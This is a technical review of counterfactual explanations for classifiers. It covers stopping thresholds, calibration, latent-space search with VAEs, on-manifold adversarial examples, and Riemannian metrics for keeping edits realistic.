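Duell and Fan (2026), in *Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations under Model Changes*, derive a robustness guarantee from the confidence threshold. Like Antorán and colleagues, they use a Bayesian classifier. Their search aims for the target class's probability to average at least 0.95 across the sampled weights, with a variance of at most 0.01. It changes pixels directly and uses a VAE only in the penalties.

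Suppose retraining changes the distribution over the weights, and let $D$ be the KL divergence between the new distribution and the old one. If the old target probability was at least $p^*$, the new one is at least

$$p^* - 2\sqrt{D/2}$$

The edit therefore keeps a probability of at least 0.5 as long as $D \leq (p^* - 0.5)^2/2$. This limit is 0 for a threshold of 0.5, 0.08 for 0.9, 0.10 for 0.95 and 0.12 for 0.99. By this measure, raising the threshold from 0.9 to 0.99 adds much less protection than raising it from 0.5 to 0.9. The proof includes a factor of 2 that is unnecessary because a probability always lies between 0 and 1. Removing it from the proof makes every limit four times as large.

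Even the larger limits on $D$ are small compared with the values ordinary retraining produces. Duell and Fan's formula for $D$ adds up a contribution from every weight. If a network has 10,000 weights and retraining moves the mean of each by just 1% of its standard deviation, $D$ is already 0.5. The example for which they list figures uses breast cancer records. They changed only the last layer, with a very small step size and 1% more data at a time, and $D$ stayed below 0.0005 and the edit's probability above 0.997. This confirms the bound for tiny updates, but the bound guarantees little after a full retraining.

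### The same number means different things for different classifiers

In the RobX table, the median score of real target-class examples is about 0.99 on Breast Cancer and 0.74 on HELOC. The Breast Cancer networks are also more accurate, with a balanced accuracy of 97% compared with 73% for the HELOC networks. A search with a threshold of 0.95 must therefore reach a score that is ordinary for real target-class examples on Breast Cancer but unusually high for those on HELOC.

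A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. When it gives images a 0.9 probability of belonging to a class, 90% of them should belong to it. If the classifier is overconfident, the true share might be only 70%, and the search then stops at a more ambiguous image than the threshold suggests.

Overconfidence is a natural result of training with cross-entropy, the loss $-\log p$ for the correct class. Once a network classifies every training image correctly, it can still lower this loss by multiplying all its scores by a constant. The labels stay the same, but the probabilities move closer to 0 and 1. The usual correction is to divide the scores by a number called the temperature, $T$, before converting them to probabilities:

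$$p = \sigma(s/T)$$

A temperature above 1 makes the classifier less confident, and one below 1 makes it more confident. Developers choose $T$ on held-out images so that the probabilities match the observed frequencies. On the parabola, changing the temperature moves every stopping point except the decision boundary.

| Temperature | Distance at 0.5 | Distance at 0.9 | Distance at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
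| 0.5 | 1.41 | 2.02 | 2.73 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 2.67 | 4.20 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 4.07 | 7.41 |

All three classifiers make the same decision on every image, yet the edit at a threshold of 0.99 is 2.7 times as large for the least confident classifier as for the most confident. Comparing two classifiers at that threshold could therefore suggest that one requires a much larger edit to reverse its decision, even if they differ only in temperature. Setting the threshold from the distribution of target probabilities on real target-class images, as Kostrzewa and Zięba do with stability scores, removes this effect.

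Calibration only partly solves the problem, because developers measure it on real images, few of which lie between two classes. A classifier that is well calibrated on a test set can therefore still be very overconfident on the images that a search passes through.

Kostrzewa and colleagues suspect that poor calibration caused one of their more surprising results. They ran RobX on HELOC with logistic regression. At the lowest threshold for which RobX always found a valid edit, classifiers trained on new data accepted only 43% of the edits. At the highest workable threshold, these classifiers accepted 99.6%, but the L1 distance rose from 1.30 to 4.68.

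High thresholds also take longer to reach, because the gradient of $-\log p$ contains the factor $1-p$, which falls from 0.1 at a probability of 0.9 to 0.01 at 0.99. On the parabola with a step size of 0.1 and no penalty, the search passes 0.9 after nine steps but needs nearly 40 to reach 0.99. A similarity penalty can prevent it from reaching 0.99.

### What happens to the images as the threshold rises?

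In the first version of the Latent-CF paper, Balasubramanian and colleagues repeated their comparison on 4s and 9s with target probabilities above 0.5. They plotted the average results with 95% confidence intervals, but gave exact figures only for 0.5. As the target rose, the pixel searches produced images further from the distribution of real digits, with stronger changes around the border. Latent-CF's in-distribution score stayed fairly stable.

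The sweep excludes Prototype-CF because its loss only sets a lower bound on confidence, so it can't be used to target a particular value.

The result supports using a decoder when the threshold is high, although this pixel-by-pixel score doesn't measure whether the images were still digits. The sweep also covers only one pair of digits, and a 4 needs little change to become a 9.

Theobald and colleagues ran a harder test on all ten digits, with a threshold of 0.99 and a limit of 500 steps. They set the L1 penalty to $\lambda = 0.001$ because higher values of $\lambda$ kept the search from reaching the target class. They also trained the classifier on adversarial examples, which tends to make counterfactuals look better, but searching pixel space for a way to turn a 5 into a 1 still produced a noisy image that didn't resemble any digit. REVISE, which searches a VAE's latent space, produced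 cleaner images and reached 0.99. Some were convincing, but it turned the same 5 into an arbitrary symbol that the classifier labeled a 1.

Averaging the loss over 50 image classifiers hardly helped. The 2024 version of the paper shows six edits made with such an ensemble, of which Theobald and colleagues describe one (8 to 0) as unrealistic, one (0 to 9) as ambiguous and one (3 to 8) as not belonging to the target class. Even combined with a high threshold, the ensemble did not ensure a recognisable digit.

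### Why 0.99 can be as fragile as 0.5

Theobald and colleagues trace these failures to a sudden jump in the probability an image classifier assigns to the target class along a straight path between two digits' codes. They trained 50 image classifiers to check that the jump wasn't specific to one.

Their explanation has two parts. First, the classes are separated in pixel space, and the classifier's training set has no examples from the gap between them. The classifier's boundary can therefore fall anywhere in the gap, and cross-entropy favours a steep one. Second, the VAE compresses the gap. Most of its latent space represents its training images, which leaves only a thin layer for the unrealistic images between classes. The classifier's confidence in the target class rises from 0 to 1 within that layer, so a search that enters it soon meets the threshold and stops, although the image isn't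 yet a realistic member of the target class.

Making the parabola's classifier 50 times steeper shows why a higher threshold doesn't help. The boundary is still at a code of 1, but the search reaches a confidence of 0.9 at a code of 1.01, 0.99 at 1.02 and 0.9999 at 1.05. If a person recognised the target class only from a code of 1.3 onwards, none of these thresholds would produce a recognisable image. Averaging several steep classifiers doesn't help much either, because their outputs all rise sharply within the same thin layer around the boundary.

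The measured curves support the claim about steepness. Theobald and colleagues compared paths from a 5 to a 1 and found that the jump also took up a smaller share of the path in latent space than in pixel space, as the compression account predicts.

It is less certain that searches stop inside the layer, because a search could easily jump over a layer that thin and land among realistic images. In a separate test with a two-dimensional latent space, REVISE ended far from the region of the 1s. It seems more likely that the search left the data altogether than that it stopped just short of its target. The steepness still matters in this case, because the classifier was also highly confident in regions well beyond the real digits.

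### Training the classifier on latent codes

The remedy that Theobald and colleagues propose, Clarity, replaces the image classifier with an ensemble of $M$ classifiers $C_1, \dots, C_M$ that take a latent code as input. The search minimises

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \ell(C_m(z), t) + \lambda\, d(z, z_0)$$

where $z_0$ is the mean of the encoder's distribution for the input. It stops when the average target probability exceeds the threshold or the search runs out of steps, and only then decodes the image.

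These classifiers work in latent space, which lacks the wide gaps of pixel space, so they are less likely to learn a steep, arbitrary boundary. Along the same straight paths, their probabilities rose gradually, without the local peaks that can trap a search. Searching with a single latent classifier turned a 6 into a convincing 3 with the same stroke thickness, but changing a 5 into a 1 left artefacts. Using the ensemble made the 1 much more realistic.

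Part of the ensemble's advantage may be that averaging makes the threshold harder to reach. In an ensemble of 50, a single member that gives the target class a probability near 0 keeps the average no higher than about 0.98, so the search can't stop at 0.99 until practically every member agrees. The same is true of an ensemble of image classifiers, but requiring agreement does little to rule out unrealistic images if all the classifiers are confident about the same ones.

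The new classifier is less accurate than the image classifiers. In the 2022 version, it classified about 96% of MNIST test digits correctly and they classified about 99%, so it made roughly four times as many errors. In the 2024 version, the figures were 98% and 99%, which is still double the error rate, though Theobald and colleagues describe this as no loss of performance.

The evidence that Clarity's images are better is mostly visual. The comparison on digits shows six edits, and in the 2024 version the researchers chose $\lambda$ for each method by looking at the results. They didn't measure how often people recognised the target digit across a test set. In the 2022 version, Clarity and the ensemble version of REVISE gave similar results on faces, where the task was to change only the hair colour. Clarity stayed closer to the original in some cases, while REVISE sometimes changed the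 person's gender or added makeup.

Clarity also explains only its own classifier, not an existing one. *LeapFactual* addresses a related problem with a method meant to produce reliable edits even where the classifier's learned boundary differs from the true boundary between the classes.

### Showing a series of images

A program can show several images from the same search, each with its target probability, instead of choosing one threshold. It runs the search once to the highest threshold and saves every code along the way. For each target probability, it finds the two consecutive codes whose probabilities lie on either side of the target and bisects between them. On the parabola, a series at 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99 uses the codes 0.34, 1.00, 1.49 and 1.93. This adds little computation, because most of the work goes into reaching the last image.

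Equal steps in probability work badly for a steep classifier. With the parabola's classifier made 50 times steeper, the images at probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 have codes of 0.99 and 1.01 and look practically identical. Spacing the images evenly by distance and printing the probability under each works better. A series labelled 0.00, 0.00, 1.00, 1.00 shows the sudden jump, which a single image labelled 0.99 would not. If the search stops right after the jump, the program can continue for a fixed distance to show what lies beyond it.

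*Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) includes a series of this kind for photographs, with images taken at equal intervals as the edit is generated. The intervals follow the generator's schedule, so the probability the classifier assigns to the target class can change a lot or very little from one image to the next.

A series also lets people judge the threshold. For the open-topped 4, a viewer can pick the first image they would call a 9 and compare it with the first image the classifier labels a 9. If the classifier switches much earlier, it is responding to something other than the closed top, or it is confident about images that aren't yet digits.

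## Why can an edit pass the stopping rule and still be unrealistic?

The stopping rule checks only the classifier's output, so it accepts any image that reaches the required target probability. Theobald and colleagues traced some unrealistic results to classifiers whose confidence jumps before the image convincingly resembles the target class. But a search can also go wrong when confidence rises gradually. The code may move outside the region on which the decoder trained, or the decoder may lose detail that the classifier uses. One change to the code may alter several features of the image. The classifier may also misclassify a realistic image.

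### Codes outside the training region

A decoder turns every code into an image, including codes far from any it received during training. For codes that far away, both the decoder and the classifier extrapolate, so the classifier can give a high target probability to an image that resembles nothing in the data.

Suppose all the training codes in the parabola example lay between −1 and 1. The decoder has learned the curve in that range, but beyond 1 it continues in a straight line, as many networks eventually do outside their training data, and decodes $z$ as $(z, 2z-1)$ instead of $(z, z^2)$. With a threshold of 0.5, the search stops at a code of 1, where the image is still realistic. With a threshold of 0.99, it stops at 2.15 and returns $(2.15, 3.30)$. A realistic image whose first pixel is 2.15 would have a second pixel of 4.62.

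Zaher and colleagues show similar failures with StyleGAN2, a generator that produces much sharper images than a VAE. Gradient descent on the classification loss alone stretched one face and distorted the area under its chin. It also gave a leaf a pointed outgrowth that broke the leaf's symmetry.

One way to detect the problem is to measure the distance from the final code to the nearest training code, then compare it with the same distance for held-out images. Another is to encode the final image and compare the result with the final code. If the two codes are very different, the image probably lies outside the range that the VAE represents well. A match is weaker evidence that the image is realistic, because the encoder may be extrapolating too.

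### Why the most probable code isn't typical

The prior density $p(z)$ looks like an easier test, but it works badly when codes are long. For a standard Gaussian prior, the density is proportional to $e^{-\|z\|^2/2}$, so it is highest at the origin. Almost no codes lie near the origin, though, because there is so little space there. In $d$ dimensions, the volume of a thin shell at distance $r$ is proportional to $r^{d-1}$, so the probability of drawing a code at that distance is proportional to

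$$r^{d-1} e^{-r^2/2}$$

The probability density of a code's distance $r$ from the origin is largest at $r = \sqrt{d-1}$. With 100 numbers in the code, the peak is at 9.95, and about two thirds of codes lie between 9.3 and 10.7 from the origin. Fewer than one in ten trillion lies within 5 of the origin, although the density of the codes themselves is about $5 \times 10^{21}$ times higher at the origin than at a distance of 10. Similarly, if a biased coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, but a typical sequence has about 40 tails.

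The decoder therefore receives almost no codes near the origin during training, so a high density there is weak evidence that its output will be realistic. A penalty on $\|z\|_2^2$ can stop a code from drifting too far out, which may be why a small penalty helped *GenFacts*, but a large one pulls the code inward, away from the shell. Straight paths between codes can also leave the shell, since the midpoint between two independent codes of 100 numbers is typically only 7.1 from the origin.

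Limiting each number separately doesn't solve this. Stutz and colleagues kept every number in a ten-number code between −2 and 2. Those limits exclude the 37% of random draws from the prior that have at least one number outside that range. Yet they allow a code with all ten numbers at 2, which is 6.3 from the origin. Only about one draw in 59,000 is at least that far out.

A better test compares the length of the final code with the lengths of training images' codes, using the encoder's mean for both. The theoretical length $\sqrt{d}$ can be misleading because a VAE may leave some code numbers unused, and the encoder's means for those numbers are near zero. If half of 100 numbers are unused, ordinary mean codes have a length of about 7 rather than 10. An unusual length is a warning sign, but an edit can still be unrealistic when its code has a typical length, because some codes of that length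 lie in gaps between classes. The argument about length hardly applies to a two-number code, because 39% of draws lie within 1 of the origin.

### Detail that the decoder loses

A weak decoder can change the classifier's answer by itself, by blurring the image. If a classifier judges age partly by wrinkles, a blurred face will look younger to it. Blur can also remove the evidence for both classes, so the search has to find another feature that changes the answer.

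Goldwasser and Hooker show a handwritten 6 that their classifier misclassified as a 0. The classifier gave the original image a 0.15 probability of being a 6. Encoding and decoding the image raised this probability to 0.27 before the search began. The search then lengthened the stroke at the top left, and the probability reached 0.70 after 1,000 steps. Reconstruction therefore accounted for more than a fifth of the total rise.

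Classifying the reconstruction separately, as described earlier, shows whether the VAE's blur alone changes the decision for a single image. Repeating this across a whole test set shows whether the effect is systematic. If many reconstructed 6s become 0s but few 0s become 6s, blur biases the classifier towards 0, and edits towards 0 need extra scrutiny.

It also helps to put the lost detail back into the final image:

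$$x'' = D(z) + \left(x - D(E(x))\right)$$

If the classifier assigns $x''$ to the original class, the edit changed the decision only in combination with the blur. This test suits edits that leave most of the image in place, because if the search has moved a stroke, the restored detail will be in the wrong position.

Some decoders are too weak for the check to be useful. Stutz and colleagues combined a VAE with a generative adversarial network and searched the combined model's latent space for images that would fool a classifier. The images of letters were mostly convincing, though an A was occasionally misshapen. Most of the face images were not very realistic, even at only 56 by 48 pixels, and they attribute this to the generative model.

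### Features that change together

The generative model may have caused the unwanted changes to gender and makeup in the hair-colour test by Theobald and colleagues. Blond hair, makeup and gender are correlated in a collection of celebrity photographs, so a generative model trained on it can learn to change them together.

A short calculation shows how much an unrelated feature will move. Let $g_a$ be the gradient of hair colour with respect to the code, and $g_b$ the gradient of makeup. If the classifier depends only on hair colour, a small search step moves the code by $\kappa g_a$ for some number $\kappa$. Hair colour changes by $\kappa\|g_a\|^2$ and makeup by $\kappa\, g_a^\top g_b$, so the ratio is

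$$\frac{\text{change in makeup}}{\text{change in hair colour}} = \frac{\|g_b\|}{\|g_a\|}\cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients. Makeup stays the same only if they are at right angles. With gradients of equal length at 60 degrees, makeup changes half as much as hair colour, even though the classifier doesn't use it at all.

To measure such changes, Goldwasser and Hooker train a separate model $h_a$ to predict each labelled attribute, such as glasses or lipstick. The score for an attribute is

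$$\phi_a = \frac{h_a(x') - h_a(x)}{\text{range of the attribute}}$$

If the predicted probability of lipstick rises from 0.1 to 0.6, the score is 0.5. Fitting simple linear models to latent codes avoids training a new network for each attribute. Using the reconstruction instead of $x$ would keep blur from affecting the score.

The scores cover only labelled attributes, so a change in the background may go unnoticed. The predictors can also learn the same correlations as the generative model. A lipstick predictor that partly relies on hair colour will give a higher lipstick score whenever the hair turns blond. Testing it on people who break the pattern, such as blond men, will show this reliance. Some features should change together, though. For example, a real smile moves the cheeks as well as the mouth.

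### Realistic images that the classifier gets wrong

If a classifier makes errors on realistic images, a search for a high target probability may find one of those errors. The result is an on-manifold adversarial example. Stutz and colleagues define it as an altered version $\tilde{x}$ of an image with label $y$ such that

$$f(\tilde{x}) \neq y \quad\text{but}\quad p(y|\tilde{x}) > p(y'|\tilde{x}) \text{ for every other label } y'$$

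Here $f(\tilde{x})$ is the classifier's label, and $p$ describes the real data rather than the classifier's output. In other words, the classifier's label changes even though the original label is still the most likely one under $p$.

Their method runs the same loop as a counterfactual search, but the only goal is to make the classifier wrong, and each of the ten code numbers can move by at most 0.3. To keep the true label the same, they trained a separate generative model for each class, so the decoder for 8s was trained only on 8s. The edits were harder to find than ordinary adversarial noise, and they were visible. One removed the tail of an 8, and another the collar of a pullover.

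An ordinary counterfactual search uses one decoder for all classes, so it has no such guarantee in either direction, and someone has to look at the image. In *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (2018), paid workers labelled each generated image, and an attack counted as successful only if their label disagreed with the classifier's. *Fine-grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2019) repeated this for 4,800 adversarial images of scenes and objects, made with StyleGAN. Three workers labelled each one, and the majority label matched the original for 99.2% of the images. In a separate test, workers found the adversarial images about as realistic as StyleGAN's ordinary output. They judged 74.7% of the ordinary images to be real photographs, compared with 74.3% and 70.8% for two kinds of adversarial image.

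The same procedure works for counterfactual images, with the opposite aim. People label the final image without seeing the original or knowing the target class, and the share who choose the target class can be reported alongside validity.

Automatic measures can miss unrealistic edits. Zaher and colleagues ran REVISE in StyleGAN2's latent space on photographs of cats, dogs and wild animals, and it changed the classifier's label 98% of the time. They also measured the edits' semantic margin, which is positive when an edit lies among real members of the target class in the feature space of a network trained to resist adversarial examples. REVISE averaged −0.48. The usual FID is also a poor guide to realism. Two other methods had similar FIDs, 12.9 and 12.7, but scored 37.8 and 28.3 when a robust network supplied the features. The semantic margin still depends on a network's features, so it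 can supplement human labels but not replace them.

### Are counterfactuals and adversarial examples the same thing?

Wachter and colleagues regarded adversarial perturbations as counterfactuals, but saw two differences between adversarial examples and useful explanations. Research on adversarial examples used distances that favour tiny changes to many variables, whereas an explanation should change only a few. They also suspected that adversarial images lie slightly outside the set of real images. A counterfactual should describe a "possible world", which they considered at least as important as closeness to the original. They added that counterfactuals would not be reliable explanations for images until researchers could describe the set of natural images better, and this caution applies directly to latent search.

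Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, reject both differences. They counter the argument from distance with the one-pixel attack, which makes a network misclassify most images by changing a single pixel. The change is as sparse as possible and a person can see it, but it explains nothing. They counter the argument from possible worlds by pointing out that manipulated images exist and that some adversarial images still fool a classifier after someone prints and photographs them.

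They argue instead that the difference is one of meaning, because income and age mean something to the person who receives an explanation, but the redness of one pixel does not. On this view, image classifiers will remain unexplained until researchers find out what their internal features mean. The closed-top 4 is a problem for this argument because its individual pixels mean no more than those of the noisy 4, yet a person understands the edit at once. Whether a person understands an edit seems to depend on the meaning of the whole change, whatever numbers the computer uses to represent it.

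Freiesleben (2020) makes a similar objection in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*. Adversarial examples also exist for variables with clear meanings. For instance, a loan applicant might get approved by claiming to own two more pets. Freiesleben also argues that counterfactuals and adversarial examples can't be identical concepts. A classifier that is right about every image that has a correct label would still have counterfactuals, because some 9 is closest to any given 3, but it would have no adversarial examples, because nobody could fool it.

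In Freiesleben's definition, an adversarial example must be misclassified but only has to be fairly close to the original. A counterfactual need not be misclassified, but it must be as close to the original as possible, because otherwise the explanation may include changes that made no difference. If a rejected woman sees an accepted profile with a higher income and a different gender, she may conclude that gender mattered when the higher income alone would have been enough. By this strict standard, a search that continues to a probability of 0.99 doesn't produce a counterfactual, though Freiesleben allows that the image may still be a useful explanation.

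The table applies these criteria to five edits of the open-topped 4, assuming that the classifier labels all of them 9.

| Edited image | Few pixels changed | Realistic | What people see | Adversarial by Freiesleben's definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top closed | Yes | Yes | 9 | No |
| Faint noise everywhere | No | No | 4 | Yes |
| One stray white pixel | Yes | No | 4 | Yes |
| Slightly bolder strokes | No | Yes | 4 | Yes |
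| Unrecognisable symbol | No | No | Neither | No |

Misclassification separates the adversarial edits from the rest, but sparsity and realism do not. The unrecognisable symbol in the last row has no correct label, so it can't be misclassified. A definition based on misclassification therefore doesn't count it as adversarial, even though it is a failed explanation. The definition also requires a correct label for every edited image, which takes a lot of work to obtain. Freiesleben suggests that a causal model might one day supply these labels, but doubts that such models suit pixels.

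A distance measure that better matched human judgement wouldn't necessarily exclude adversarial images. Freiesleben notes that these often look almost identical to the originals, so the measure would rate them as very close.

Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, put the similarity on a formal footing. They compared C-CHVAE, which looks for counterfactuals in a VAE's latent space, with an attack that looks for natural adversarial examples in the latent space of a generative adversarial network. Up to notation, the two objectives are

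$$\min_\delta \|\delta\| \;\text{ subject to }\; f(D(E(x)+\delta)) \neq f(x)$$

$$\min_{z} \|z - E(x)\| \;\text{ subject to }\; f(D(z)) \neq f(x)$$

where $f$ returns a label. Substituting $z = E(x) + \delta$ turns the second into the first. The equivalence requires both methods to use the same encoder and decoder, and C-CHVAE to be free to change every input. Even then, the two searches can return different results. If one stops within a distance $r_1$ of the input's code and the other within $r_2$, and the decoder never stretches distances by more than a factor $L$, the two results differ by at most $L(r_1 + r_2)$.

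On tabular data, Pawelczyk and colleagues ranked the inputs by how much each method changed them. For neural networks, the rankings from the two latent methods had an average correlation of 1.00 on criminal-justice records and 0.98 on income records. The rankings from C-CHVAE, one of the latent methods, had correlations of only 0.63 to 0.70 with those from two attacks that change the inputs directly. The rankings therefore depended more on whether a method searched a latent space than on whether it was meant to explain or to attack.

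They also show that for a linear classifier, the 2017 search can take the same step as the DeepFool attack. This step is the closed form given earlier for a code, applied to the raw inputs. The penalty weight they give for exact agreement, $\|w\|^2/(\|w\|^2-1)$, appears to be wrong. With $w = (2, 1)$, it is 1.25, and their formula moves the score only 80% of the way to its target. The two steps match exactly only in the limit as the penalty weight approaches zero.

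This is consistent with Freiesleben's distinction. Even when two methods solve the same problem and return the same image, whether that image is adversarial depends on its correct label, which neither method's objective includes.

### Is it enough to stay on the manifold?

Staying on the manifold removes many ways to fool a classifier. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) emphasises how many directions lead away from a low-dimensional manifold. A ten-dimensional manifold in the space of 784-pixel images has 774 such directions, and a latent search rules out nearly all of them. If Wachter and colleagues were right that adversarial images lie outside the set of real ones, this would be enough to exclude them.

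Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied classifier errors on data whose manifold they knew exactly. Their two classes were concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3. They trained a network on 50 million points and found no errors when they tested it on 20 million more. A gradient search that never left the sphere still found errors. On the inner sphere, the nearest error was on average 0.18 from a given point, while the two closest of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

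The explanation is related to the shell of typical codes. In high dimensions, nearly all of a sphere's surface lies close to any given equator, so even a small cap of errors around a pole extends almost to where most points are. If a classifier is wrong on a share $\mu$ of the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of dimensions and $\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)$ is the value that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds with probability $\mu$. With 500 dimensions and a 1% error rate, this is 0.10. Reducing the error rate to one in ten million raises it only to 0.23.

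The sphere result disproves the general claim that staying on the manifold is enough, but it is weaker evidence about images. Gilmer and colleagues found no errors with the same search in fewer than 100 dimensions, and most estimates of the MNIST manifold's dimension are well below that. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, treats the sphere result as a warning about geometry that probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

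Stutz and colleagues ran an experiment that is closer to a latent search. In their font dataset, they held the letter and font fixed, so an edit could only shift, rotate, scale or slant the letter, and they still found edits that changed the classifier's answer. These errors became rarer as they trained the classifier on more images, and its error rate on ordinary test images fell in step. This suggests that they are ordinary mistakes that a search is good at finding. Together with the human labels for StyleGAN images, these results are strong evidence that a realistic edit can change the classifier's answer without changing the image's true class. Zaher and colleagues agree that realism alone isn't enough, but argue that a different measure of distance can make up for it.

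### When an edit without visible meaning is still useful

Even with the noisy 4, it is true that the classifier labels one image 4 and the other 9. Wachter and colleagues' definition requires only this.

An edit that changes the classifier's decision is often enough for a developer looking for faults, even if the new decision is wrong. Freiesleben says misclassified counterfactuals are desirable for finding bugs, contesting decisions and improving robustness. If bolder strokes make a classifier label a 4 as a 9, the classifier has a flaw that more training might fix. Stutz and colleagues trained classifiers on their on-manifold adversarial examples and reduced the error rate on ordinary test images, especially when they had few training images and an accurate generative model. Someone challenging an automated decision can also use such an edit to show that an irrelevant change would have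 reversed the outcome.

The type of failure affects how serious the fault is. An edit that depends on blur shows that the classifier is sensitive to blur, which matters if some cameras are out of focus. The developer has to describe this as a sensitivity to blur, not to the stroke that the search moved. An image from outside the decoder's training region matters most when an attacker can submit any image, and much less when every image comes from the same hospital scanner.

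The edit is much less useful for learning what separates the two classes or which feature led to a particular decision. If an invisible change reverses a tumour classification, a doctor learns that the classifier is fragile, but not which feature of the tumour it relied on.

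## Can a better measure of distance keep the search realistic?

Equal steps in the latent space can change the image by very different amounts, and a plain gradient step doesn't account for this. Some newer methods measure each step by how much it changes the image, or features that people would notice. Another method keeps the ordinary distance between codes and adds a penalty for codes that are improbable in the target class.

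### The pullback metric

If the code moves by a small amount $\Delta z$, the image moves by about $J\,\Delta z$, where $J$ is the decoder's Jacobian. The squared distance between the two images is therefore

$$\|J\,\Delta z\|^2 = \Delta z^\top (J^\top J)\,\Delta z$$

The matrix $J^\top J$ is called the pullback metric because it pulls distances between images back to the latent space. For a code of ten numbers, it is a ten-by-ten matrix whose entries depend on the code.

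For the parabola, $J = (1, 2z)$ and the metric is a single number, $1 + 4z^2$. It is 1 at $z = 0$, 5 at $z = 1$ and 37 at $z = 3$. The square root of 37 is about 6.1, so a step of 0.1 near $z = 3$ moves the image by about 0.6.

The length of a path along the surface of decoded images is the sum of many small steps. In the earlier search from $(-2, 4)$, the boundary point $(-3, 9)$ was a third as far away as $(1, 1)$ in codes, but further away in a straight line through image space (5.10 against 4.24). Along the parabola, the distances are 5.10 and 6.13. The metric corrects most of the exaggeration but still ranks $(-3, 9)$ first, because the path to $(1, 1)$ has to follow the curve instead of cutting through unrealistic images.

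*Latent Space Oddity* (Arvanitidis, Hansen and Hauberg, 2017) tested whether such distances are more meaningful than ordinary ones by clustering the codes of MNIST digits. For the digits 0, 1 and 2, the clusters matched the true labels with a score of 78% under ordinary distance and 94% under the new metric. For 5, 6 and 9, the score rose from 65% to 81%. The new metric also includes a term for the decoder's uncertainty, so the gain doesn't come from $J^\top J$ alone.

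### Gradient descent with the inverse metric

A search can use the metric by multiplying the gradient by its inverse. Take a decoder that turns a two-number code into three pixels, $(z_1, 3z_2, 0)$. Its metric is

$$J^\top J = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 9 \end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose that brightening any of the three pixels lowers the loss equally fast. An ordinary step moves the code in the direction $(1, 3)$, which changes the image in the direction $(1, 9, 0)$. The second pixel brightens nine times as much as the first, although both affect the loss equally. Multiplying by the inverse metric changes the code's direction to $(1, 1/3)$ and the image's to $(1, 1, 0)$. A step along the pixel gradient would take this same image direction if it were confined to the surface. A second decoder that produced the same images from rescaled codes would also give this image direction.

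The metric changes the step even when the surface is flat, as it is in the three-pixel example. *The Riemannian Geometry of Deep Generative Models* (2017) found surprisingly little curvature in VAEs trained on faces and on photographs of house numbers, so a straight line between two codes is close to the shortest path. This weakens the case for following curved paths, but not for using the metric to correct the step.

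So far nothing stops the code from leaving the region where the decoder was trained. Pegios and colleagues discourage this with the uncertainty term from Arvanitidis and colleagues. Their decoder returns an average image $\mu(z)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(z)$ for each pixel, and a random image is $\mu(z) + \sigma(z)\,\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is noise with mean 0 and variance 1. Averaging the pullback metric over the noise removes the cross terms and leaves

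$$M = J_\mu^\top J_\mu + J_\sigma^\top J_\sigma$$

A separate network keeps $\sigma$ small near the training codes and raises it elsewhere. If uncertainty in the three-pixel example rises along $z_1$ fast enough to add 99 to the first entry of the metric, the search direction becomes $(0.01, 1/3)$. The code then moves almost entirely along $z_2$, where the decoder is reliable.

The added term depends on how fast $\sigma$ changes. Arvanitidis and colleagues found that public VAE code often fixes $\sigma$ at 1, which makes the term zero everywhere. Even in their own design, $\sigma$ levels off far from the training codes, so the term does little to bring back a search that has already moved far away from them.

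The full update is

$$z \leftarrow z - \eta\,\frac{r}{\|r\|_2}, \qquad r = M^{-1}\nabla_z \ell$$

Dividing by $\|r\|_2$ gives every step the same length in the code, so the metric affects only the direction. With a one-number code like the parabola's, there is only one line to move along, so the metric has no effect. The steps also can't shrink as the search nears a minimum, which makes the stopping rule more important.

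### Results on tabular data

Pegios and colleagues tested the method on two tabular datasets, using VAEs with five-number codes. One task was to change a prediction of whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, based on the 13 features of the Adult census data. They compared ordinary steps with steps under two metrics, one based on distances between decoded records and the other on distances between the classifier's last-layer features. The table gives results without a similarity penalty.

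| Steps | Method | Distance to nearest training record | L1 distance from input | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Ordinary | 0.20 | 2.97 | 99% |
| 50 | Riemannian | 0.04 | 1.00 | 70% |
| 50 | Riemannian, classifier features | 0.04 | 1.03 | 67% |
| 150 | Ordinary | 0.41 | 3.65 | 99% |
| 150 | Riemannian | 0.05 | 1.80 | 97% |
| 150 | Riemannian, classifier features | 0.05 | 1.83 | 97% |

The distances are measured only for valid edits, so the 50-step results make the Riemannian searches, which fail about a third of the time, look better than they are. After 150 steps nearly all the searches succeed, and the Riemannian results are still much closer to the data. Smaller edits alone don't explain the difference. With a similarity penalty, the ordinary search made edits of size 1.79, almost the same as the Riemannian edits, but the results were 0.14 from the nearest training record, nearly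 three times as far.

The gain was small on the second dataset, Give Me Some Credit, which has ten features and where the task is to predict financial distress. After 150 steps without a penalty, the distance to the nearest record fell from 0.026 to 0.024 with the first metric and 0.022 with the second, while validity fell from 100% to 93% and 91% respectively.

Neither dataset contains images. Pegios and colleagues say that existing ways of estimating the decoder's uncertainty work only in low-dimensional spaces, so the results may not carry over to images.

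### Measuring change in robust features

*Latent Space Cartography* (2019) points out that pulling back the distance between outputs helps only if that distance is meaningful. Pixel distance often isn't, as the shifted digits showed, and distance between a classifier's features may be no better, because small adversarial changes to an image can alter those features greatly.

Zaher and colleagues replace both with the features of a robust network, one whose training included adversarial examples so that small changes to an image hardly affect its output. Their method, Perceptual Counterfactual Geodesics (PCG), uses a ResNet-50 trained in this way on ImageNet. If $h_k$ is the output of layer $k$ and $N_k$ the number of values in it, the metric on images is

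$$G(x) = \sum_k \frac{1}{N_k}\,J_{h_k}(x)^\top J_{h_k}(x)$$

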